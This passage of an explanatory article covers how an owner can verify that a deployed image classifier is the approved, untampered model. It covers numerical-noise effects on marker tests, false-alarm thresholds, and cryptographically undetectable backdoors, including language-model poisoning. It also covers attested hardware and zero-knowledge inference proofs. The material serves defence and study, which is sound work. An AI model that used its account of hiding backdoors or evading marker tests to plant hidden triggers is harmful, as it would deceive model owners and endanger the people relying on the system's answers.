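The tests covered 75 platforms, 64 with ordinary processors and 11 with graphics cards. Given the same model and picture, these platforms produced up to 26 different lists of probabilities. The ordinary processors always repeated their own results, but 39 of the 99 outputs from graphics cards varied between runs. The number of processor cores also affected the results, because splitting the work changes the order of addition. Nine generations of Intel and AMD processors gave five different results with two cores each, and three with 16.

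Processing several pictures together in a batch also changes the rounding, so Möller and colleagues sent pictures one at a time. Cloud services tend to use batches, which may include other customers' pictures, so a marker's scores could shift slightly when the service is busy.

Compilers translate a model into faster code for a particular machine, and they rearrange its arithmetic to do so. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a compiler replaces (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer may round them differently. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, found that the mathematical libraries beneath this software also vary between Intel, Nvidia and Apple.

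### How near a tie a marker has to be

Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, on a processor and on a graphics card. In each of the 18 settings, they compared the classifier's outputs on 100 random test pictures before and after compilation. The scores always changed, but no label did. By the 3/s limit, compilation would change the labels of at most about 3% of such pictures in each setting.

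The size of the movement is less clear. Chen and colleagues report the logarithm of the largest deviation in each setting, from −11.31 to −6.42, and treat these as powers of ten. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a largest deviation of about 10⁻¹¹ over 100 pictures is hardly possible. If the logarithms are natural, the deviations run from about 0.00001 to 0.0016. These are still harmless for ordinary pictures, but the larger ones could change the label of a marker whose lead is 0.001. Chen and colleagues also searched for nearly tied inputs, and in 31 of 100 popular models they found some whose label changed after compilation.

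Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, had already used such inputs to tell machines apart by their labels. They moved pictures towards the decision boundary until the top two probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁸, or for at most 300 steps. Out of 100 pictures for each dataset, the label differed between machines for 48% of handwritten digits, 12% of clothing pictures and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. But when they replaced the digit classifier with one that had no convolutional layers, all nine machines gave identical results.

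In the follow-up paper *iNNformant* (2021), Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme looked for pictures that single out one of four processor families in Google's cloud. They succeeded for 70.5% of 400 clothing pictures and 28.25% of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each family always gave the same answer to the same picture. An owner who had recorded such a marker on the wrong family would therefore get the same changed label at every check, just as with a tampered model.

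These pictures lie closer to a tie between labels than most markers do, because the search in *iNNformant* used all four processor families, whereas a tester normally makes markers on one machine. Schlögl and colleagues could also assemble a set that identifies all four families even though the typical pixel changed by no more than about 0.03% of the brightness range. Neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image file are 0.39% apart, so saving these pictures as ordinary files would round nearly every pixel back to its original value. They work only with a service that accepts unrounded pixel values.

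A rough estimate shows when noise starts to matter for markers in ordinary files. Suppose their leads are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, as in the earlier example with 8-bit pixels, and a change of machine moves each lead by η, up or down with equal chance. As in that example, half of the markers with leads below η change label, so the share is

η / 0.4

For η = 0.00001 this is 0.0025%, and for η = 0.0016 it is 0.4%. It reaches 1% at η = 0.004, about the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers from 4 to 8. A service that stores the weights at 32 bits but does some of the arithmetic at 16 could produce that much noise. The gap doubles whenever the numbers double in size, and SDBF favours ties between large scores, so its markers are also exposed to coarser rounding.

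Splitting a model across several graphics cards can also change its labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran the same weights on one card and on two or four. They searched for small alterations to radiology pictures that left the label correct on one card but made it wrong on several. They found such alterations for 21% to 27% of pictures with ResNet-18 and 38% to 43% with RCLIP, another medical-image model. Running a few sensitive layers at higher precision cut the two-card rates to 1% or less. These figures are for deliberately provoked changes, because the search optimised each picture against both set-ups. Markers made without reference to both set-ups should change label less often.

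### Decoding and resizing

Most image services receive a file, decode it and resize the picture before running the network. Two JPEG decoders may produce values that differ by one brightness level at some pixels. Resizing methods can differ more. One method might shrink a row of two pixels with values 0 and 255 to a single pixel by keeping the first value, 0, while another averages them and returns 127 or 128.

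For the handwritten 7 used earlier to explain BADV, the lead shrinks by 50 points if every pixel moves across the whole brightness range in the worst direction. If every pixel moves by only one level in that direction, the lead shrinks by 50/255, or about 0.2. If the 784 pixels matter equally and each moves one level up or down at random, most of the effect cancels, and the typical shift is 0.2/√784, or about 0.007. That is still more than four times the largest deviation caused by compilation, even on the less favourable reading of Chen and colleagues' figures.

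The owner can avoid most of this by making markers at the network's exact input size and saving them in a lossless format such as PNG. Saving rounds the pixel values, so the owner should reopen the saved file and record the label for that version. If the service converts every upload to JPEG, the owner should apply the same conversion before recording the labels.

Replacing the resizing program doesn't change the weights, so if a provider does this and sets off an alarm, the alarm is false by the definition used here. The owner may still want to know about the replacement, because it could also change the labels users get for their pictures.

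### Requiring more than one changed label

Raising an alarm at a single changed label works well when noise never changes labels. Suppose instead that numerical noise changes each of 20 markers with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm on an untouched model is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18% per check. If the noise also varies independently from week to week, an owner who checks weekly has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm within ten weeks.

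The owner can instead wait for t changed labels. If each of n markers changes with probability q, the chance of an alarm is

1 − Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over k from 0 to t − 1, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k markers out of n. Setting q to the noise rate gives the false-alarm rate, and setting it to the triggering ratio gives the detection rate. The table shows both for 20 markers.

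| Changed labels needed | False alarms at 1% noise | Detection, ratio 50% | Detection, ratio 20% | Detection, ratio 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 1.7% | over 99.9% | 93.1% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 79.4% | 32.3% |

A higher threshold causes practically no additional missed cases when tampering changes half the markers, but when it changes one in ten, requiring two changes instead of one raises the share of missed cases from 12% to 39%.

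Using more markers can make up for the loss. At a triggering ratio of 20%, 21 markers with a threshold of one give 99% detection, but 19% of checks on an untouched model raise a false alarm. With 31 markers and a threshold of two, detection stays at 99% and the false-alarm rate falls to 3.8%. With 39 markers and a threshold of three, the false-alarm rate is 0.7%.

These figures assume that noise affects each marker independently, but a different processor or convolution method shifts all the markers' scores at once. Suppose 95% of checks run under the same conditions as the original recording and change nothing, while the other 5% run on a different processor that changes each marker's label with a probability of 20%. The average noise rate is again 1%, but a threshold of one now gives false alarms in 4.9% of checks, a threshold of two in 4.7% and a threshold of three in 4.0%. Raising the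 threshold barely helps, because when noise changes any label it usually changes several.

### Calibrating on known-good copies

An owner can find such conditions in advance by running the original model on the hardware and software that the provider is likely to use. Renting the same kinds of machine in the provider's cloud works well, because the owner controls which weights the machines run. The owner sends every marker to the model under each set of conditions and discards the markers whose labels vary.

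By the 3/s limit, the owner needs 300 independent runs with no change in a marker's label to show that its noise rate is below 1%. Runs in quick succession on a graphics card aren't independent, because TensorFlow keeps the convolution methods it chose at the start. So the owner needs to restart the program between runs, and preferably use several machines.

Discarding unstable markers removes some of the most sensitive ones. It is better to measure how far the leads move on known-good copies and choose markers whose leads are slightly larger than the biggest movement. If noise never moves a lead by more than 0.005, it won't change the labels of markers with leads near 0.01, but tampering that moves leads by 0.3 still can. Tampering that moves leads by less than 0.01, as light pruning can, will go unnoticed.

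Rounding can only swap classes with nearly equal scores, so if the deployed model returns a class that scored five points below the original label, rounding isn't the cause. To check this, the owner should store the original model's scores for all classes as well as its label. Sending the marker again a few hours later can also help. If the old label comes back, the conditions probably varied, although a provider who sends only some queries to a cheaper model would produce the same pattern.

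An owner who ships devices can remove much of the noise by giving every device the same fixed plan of the calculation. TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, can prepare such a plan in advance. Schlögl and colleagues prepared plans on three machines and ran each plan on all three. Each plan gave the same results on every machine, but plans prepared on different machines gave different results for the two larger networks. The owner should therefore use the plan that will be shipped when recording the markers' labels. Converting the model to whole-number arithmetic before approving it should also work, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits the format.

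### Authorised updates

Legitimate updates can change as many labels as tampering does, as continued training did in the SDBF experiments, so a threshold can't separate the two. The tester needs to know which version should be running. An owner who approves each update can store a set of labels for every approved version and check whether the answers match the current version's set. Gradual releases complicate this check because two versions answer queries at the same time. Suppose a provider sends 10% of queries to a new version that changes 90% of the markers. Each marker then has a 9% chance of returning a new label, and a test with 20 markers has an 85% chance of seeing at least one and raising an alarm. An owner who knows about the release can compare each answer with the labels for both versions.

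A customer of a commercial image service is in a weaker position, because the provider owns the model and may update it without notice. HAPI and *How did the model change?*, both from 2022, record how the answers of commercial interfaces changed over time. The customer can store the labels the service gives to a few hundred ordinary pictures and send the same pictures again each month. A different label means something has changed, but the provider was entitled to change it, so the customer can only ask for an explanation or retest the service before relying on it.

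### Services that sample their answers

Language models usually choose each word at random from probabilities the network computes, so an untouched model can answer the same question differently each time. Always choosing the most likely word removes this randomness, but numerical noise can still change which of two nearly tied words ranks first, and one different word can change everything after it. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a short question can produce different outputs on different systems. When Wang and colleagues moved a medical language model from a standard set-up to two graphics cards, its output changed for 25.5% of 48,622 exam questions.

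A tester therefore has to compare distributions of answers, an approach known since 2024 as model equality testing. The tester sends the same questions many times to the original and to the deployed model, and calculates how likely the observed difference would be if both models' answers had the same distribution.

Suppose the original model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the deployed model does so 60% of the time. If the tester knows the original's rate exactly and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need about 170 answers from the deployed model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they must estimate the original's rate from an equal number of its answers, they need about 360 answers from each model. At that false-alarm rate, a weekly test of an untouched model would raise two or three false alarms a year.

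## Changes that label queries cannot reveal

Some changes to a model don't alter the label of any test input, however well the tester chose the inputs. Marker tests can still reveal most trojans, because they detect side effects of the changed weights rather than the trojan's intended behaviour. For example, Le Merrer and Trédan exposed a trojan in a digit classifier by sending it squares of noise that didn't contain the trigger.

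Retraining has side effects because different inputs share the same weights. Suppose an attacker trains a face-recognition model to label a stamped picture "Buckley", and the picture activates three neurons in the last hidden layer at 2, 1 and 0. A training step adds, say, 0.1 times these activations to the weights of the class "Buckley". The stamped picture's score for "Buckley" rises by 0.1 × (2² + 1²), or 0.5. An unstamped picture activates the same neurons at 1, 0 and 3. Its score for "Buckley" rises by 0.1 × (2 × 1), or 0.2, although the attacker never trained on it. If this picture is a marker on which "Buckley" scored 0.1 below the top class, its label changes.

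Attackers also train on clean pictures to undo such shifts, but this mainly corrects the scores for those pictures and others like them. Le Merrer and Trédan describe the perfect attack as one that leaves no trace. Their markers missed very light pruning, but that pruning was not a perfect attack because it changed a few labels.

### Different weights, same answers

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a given domain. No query from that domain can distinguish them, even if the service returns every probability.

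One way to get an equivalent network is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates this by swapping two neurons. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

Rescaling a neuron also changes a network's weights without changing its answers. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 3a − b) and the next layer multiplies that by 2. For a = 2 and b = 1, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If somebody multiplies its incoming weights by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4, it contributes 20 × 0.5, which is again 10. This works because max(0, 4z) is always four times max(0, z). It fails for neurons that use the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which only rises from 0.73 at z = 1 to 0.98 at z = 4. *Parameter identifiability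 of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies conditions under which a network's function determines its weights completely, apart from reordering and rescaling neurons.

A hash of the weights would expose either change, and both count as tampering if the owner didn't authorise them. But users get the same answers as before, so they aren't harmed if a label test misses the changes. Reordering can alter the last digits of a sum, as changing the processor does, so a marker very close to a tie might still change label.

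Equivalent weights can still cause trouble when the network is later rounded or trained further. Suppose the weights in a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and somebody multiplies one neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and divides its outgoing weights by 1,000. If an engineer then rounds the layer to 256 evenly spaced levels, the levels are about 4 apart, and the incoming weights of all the other neurons become zero. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same output for every input but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. An owner would discover this only when they tried to fine-tune the model.

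A test that uses only labels misses more changes than a test that uses probabilities. Halving all the logits changes no label, just like doubling both scores in the blue-and-yellow example. But if a two-class model's logits are 4 and 2, halving them lowers the probability of the first class from 88% to 73%. This matters if the tester receives only labels while other customers receive probabilities. For example, a hospital that sends every case with a probability below 80% to a doctor would send many more cases.

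### One region among billions

Now suppose that somebody changes the model's answers in only one of N separate regions of the input space, and that the tester has no idea which. Each query falls into at most one region, so s queries test at most s of them. If every region is equally likely to be the altered one, the chance of finding it is at most

s / N

The tester can't improve on this by basing each query on earlier answers. Until a query lands in the altered region, every answer matches the original model's, so the answers don't help the tester decide where to look next. A copy of that model doesn't help either, because it contains no information about which region the attacker picked.

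The number of regions grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty-two yes-or-no features have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and a change could affect just one of them. The table assumes that the tester never tries the same region twice.

| Regions | Chance of success with a million queries | Queries for a 99% chance | Time at 100 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 95% | 1.04 million | 2.9 hours |
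| 2³² | 0.02% | 4.25 billion | 16 months |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.000000000005% | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 billion years |

A tester who draws inputs at random will sometimes try the same region again, which slows the search. If each random query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the trigger, the tester needs 4,606 queries for a 99% chance of hitting it, according to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026). With 1,000 equally likely regions and no repeats, 990 queries would give the same chance.

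The search takes longer still if the service samples its answers, because one query in the right region may not be enough. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) studies this problem for systems that choose actions. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible triggers divided by the relative entropy between the normal and altered answers, which measures how much one sample reveals. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time normally and 60% of the time in the altered region, the relative entropy is about 0.02, so the search takes on the order of 50 samples for every possible trigger.

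The bound applies only when the tester doesn't know which inputs the tampering affects. The attack on stop signs also affected only part of the input space, but that part was one of 43 traffic sign classes, and a tester can easily send pictures from every class. Trojan scans avoid the bound by relying on nearly correct triggers to have some effect too. If only the exact trigger has any effect, a nearly correct one gives the same result as any other wrong trigger.

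Such a change also has almost no effect on ordinary users, who are as unlikely as the tester to send an input from the altered region. The 3/s limit on how often users get a different label therefore still holds. The danger comes from someone who knows the region and deliberately sends an input from it.

### The undetectability theorem of 2022

The s/N bound applies to a tester who can only send queries. A tester who could also read the weights might work out which inputs the change affects. But in 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even reading the weights may not be enough to identify those inputs. In their main example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside company, which then secretly sells applicants small edits to their applications that guarantee approval.

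The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't reverse in any practical amount of time. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures and much of modern cryptography would be impossible without them.

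Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart. Anyone with a secret key can choose the model's output by slightly altering any input. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds for a tester who can query both models, and even for one who has the full description of the backdoored model. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help someone without the key make new ones.

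A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter, which sets how hard the underlying cryptographic problem is. As n grows, any such tester's advantage over guessing must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n. A tester with unlimited time could still find a difference by trying every input.

The theorem covers an owner who compares the deployed network with the original. Except with negligible probability, no efficient method of choosing markers will find one whose label this kind of backdoor changes.

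The theorem proves only that such backdoors can exist. Trojans made by ordinary retraining may still be detectable, and the experiments with markers show that many are. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through altered training data would probably fail their strictest standard of undetectability, under which the tester can read the weights, because existing statistical methods find traces of such tampering.

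The general theorem doesn't meet that standard either. Someone who inspects the backdoored model may be able to see that it contains a backdoor, even if they can't use it. For testers who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for certain networks with a single hidden layer and randomly chosen features. These proofs don't cover networks like ResNet50, and they also need stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are.

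### Later theoretical work

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result for testers who can see the weights to a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The weights of backdoored and honestly trained models then have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which kind of model it has.

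Unlike the 2022 backdoor, theirs lets the key holder take any input and find a distant one that produces almost the same output. They also point out that one of the 2022 constructions designed to go undetected by testers who have the weights is flawed, because someone without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can.

These results matter most to a buyer who has no original model to compare against. "Undetectable" here means that the model looks like one that honest training could have produced. An owner who has already approved a model only needs to check whether the deployed model is the same one. If a provider replaced the approved model with a backdoored network trained from a new random first layer, the labels of many markers would probably change.

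In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove that no detector can work against every attacker unless the number of possible data values is very small, though they add that detection can still work in specific cases. A detector has to assume something about the attack, as trojan scans do when they look for small patches.

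*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When neither side has computing limits, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it from examples. With such limits, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can tell how it works.

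*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on what attackers can do through training data alone. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the triggers too. If no efficient method can learn to recognise them, the attacker's training can't plant the backdoor.

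Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same form. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance level when it was hard. The argument distinguishes ordinary poisoning from the backdoors of 2022, but it doesn't help a label tester much. It assumes that the defender has the weights and a collection of labelled trigger inputs, perhaps from an earlier incident, and it addresses how to recover the trigger rule, not how to detect that a model has a backdoor.

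Another response is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their example is a program that adds whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result, the user almost always gets the right sum, even if the program is wrong about x + y itself.

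The method needs no access to the network beyond queries, but it relies on a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different questions. The proofs cover tasks whose true labels closely follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs, such as a way to split a picture of a wolf into two random pictures whose labels determine that the original shows a wolf.

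Adding random noise to each picture and averaging the model's outputs is easier to apply. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the alteration that activates it. The user therefore has to know how large that alteration could be. More noise also makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger alteration.

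### Hardware and proofs for an untrusted provider

All the marker tests assume that the provider treats a marker like any other query. Hoque and colleagues found that markers stand out from ordinary inputs, and that a provider who recognises them can remove the markers' advantage. An owner who can't rely on the provider's honesty needs evidence about the computation itself, which two technologies can supply.

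Attested hardware is a processor with a protected area of memory and a secret signing key from the manufacturer. When the provider loads the model into the protected area, the processor computes a hash of the program and the weights and signs the hash. The owner checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved model's hash. A match shows that the processor loaded the approved model, which a hash sent by the provider without the processor's signature would not show.

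The owner also has to know that the answers come from that processor. Otherwise the provider could load the approved model on one machine and answer customers from another. To prevent this, the program in the protected area can sign each answer with a key that the processor's signed statement authenticates. The provider has to use suitable hardware, run the agreed program and pass on the signed statements. The owner has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to physical attack, even though the chip may be in the suspected company's building. A hash taken when the model is loaded doesn't by itself reveal a bit that flips later.

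The processor runs the network only once for each answer, so most of the overhead comes from the special hardware and from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the protected area. The overhead depends on the hardware and the size of the pictures.

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in a chip. The provider, or the owner on its behalf, first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which the provider returns a proof with each answer, which anyone with the commitment can check without seeing the weights.

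*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that zkCNN, a proof system for convolutional networks, should prevent a provider from producing an acceptable proof for a label that the committed model doesn't give to that input. zkCNN also offers proofs of a model's accuracy, but its developers didn't define security for them, so it is unclear what those proofs formally guarantee. An owner checking for tampering needs only the proof for each label.

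Such a proof also covers changes confined to a secret region. If the approved model has no trojan and the provider adds one, the provider can't prove that the approved model produced the false label when somebody sends the trigger. The party relying on the answer has to check the proof before acting on the answer. A door with a face scanner, for example, should stay locked until its controller has verified the proof. If the approved model already contained the trojan, the proof for the false label would be valid, and attested hardware would correctly report that it had loaded the approved weights.

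The provider has to cooperate more closely than in a label test, because it must run the proof software and hold the committed weights. The owner may also have to approve a slightly different model, because the 2025 system represents all weights as whole numbers. The owner should convert the model and check its accuracy before committing to the converted version.

Making proofs takes a lot of computation, but checking them can take little. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* reports that its proof size and checking time stay constant as models grow, and that its design can support a language model with 671 billion parameters. The design also saves computation by reusing the proof for a weight matrix in later calculations.

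*ZKTorch* (2025) produced proofs for every model in the edge section of MLPerf Inference, a standard set of speed tests. The models include a network that finds objects in 800-by-800-pixel pictures, the image classifier ResNet50, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A single server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory generated all the proofs. ResNet50 alone may need far less memory, because its weights take up about 0.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each and the same server also handled models with billions of parameters.

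Commercial services haven't widely adopted proofs of inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the four AI vendors it examined offers them as a product, and for the largest models the extra time and computing are orders of magnitude above what would be commercially viable. Researchers have demonstrated proofs for small models, and some are trying to reduce the overhead by verifying only selected parts of a calculation or by combining proofs with protected hardware. Proofs are more realistic for image classifiers, which are much smaller than the largest language models.

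An owner could also ask for proofs of only some answers. The provider would answer every query first. The owner would then collect pictures and answers from customers and demand proofs for 300 answers chosen at random. If the provider had been running a cheaper model that gave a different label for 1% of pictures, there would be about a 95% chance that it couldn't prove at least one of the 300. The provider has no markers to recognise, and the owner doesn't need to run the original model. But if an attacker had used a trojan three times in a million queries, the 300 proofs would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one of them. A system that opens doors or approves loans would need a proof with every answer.
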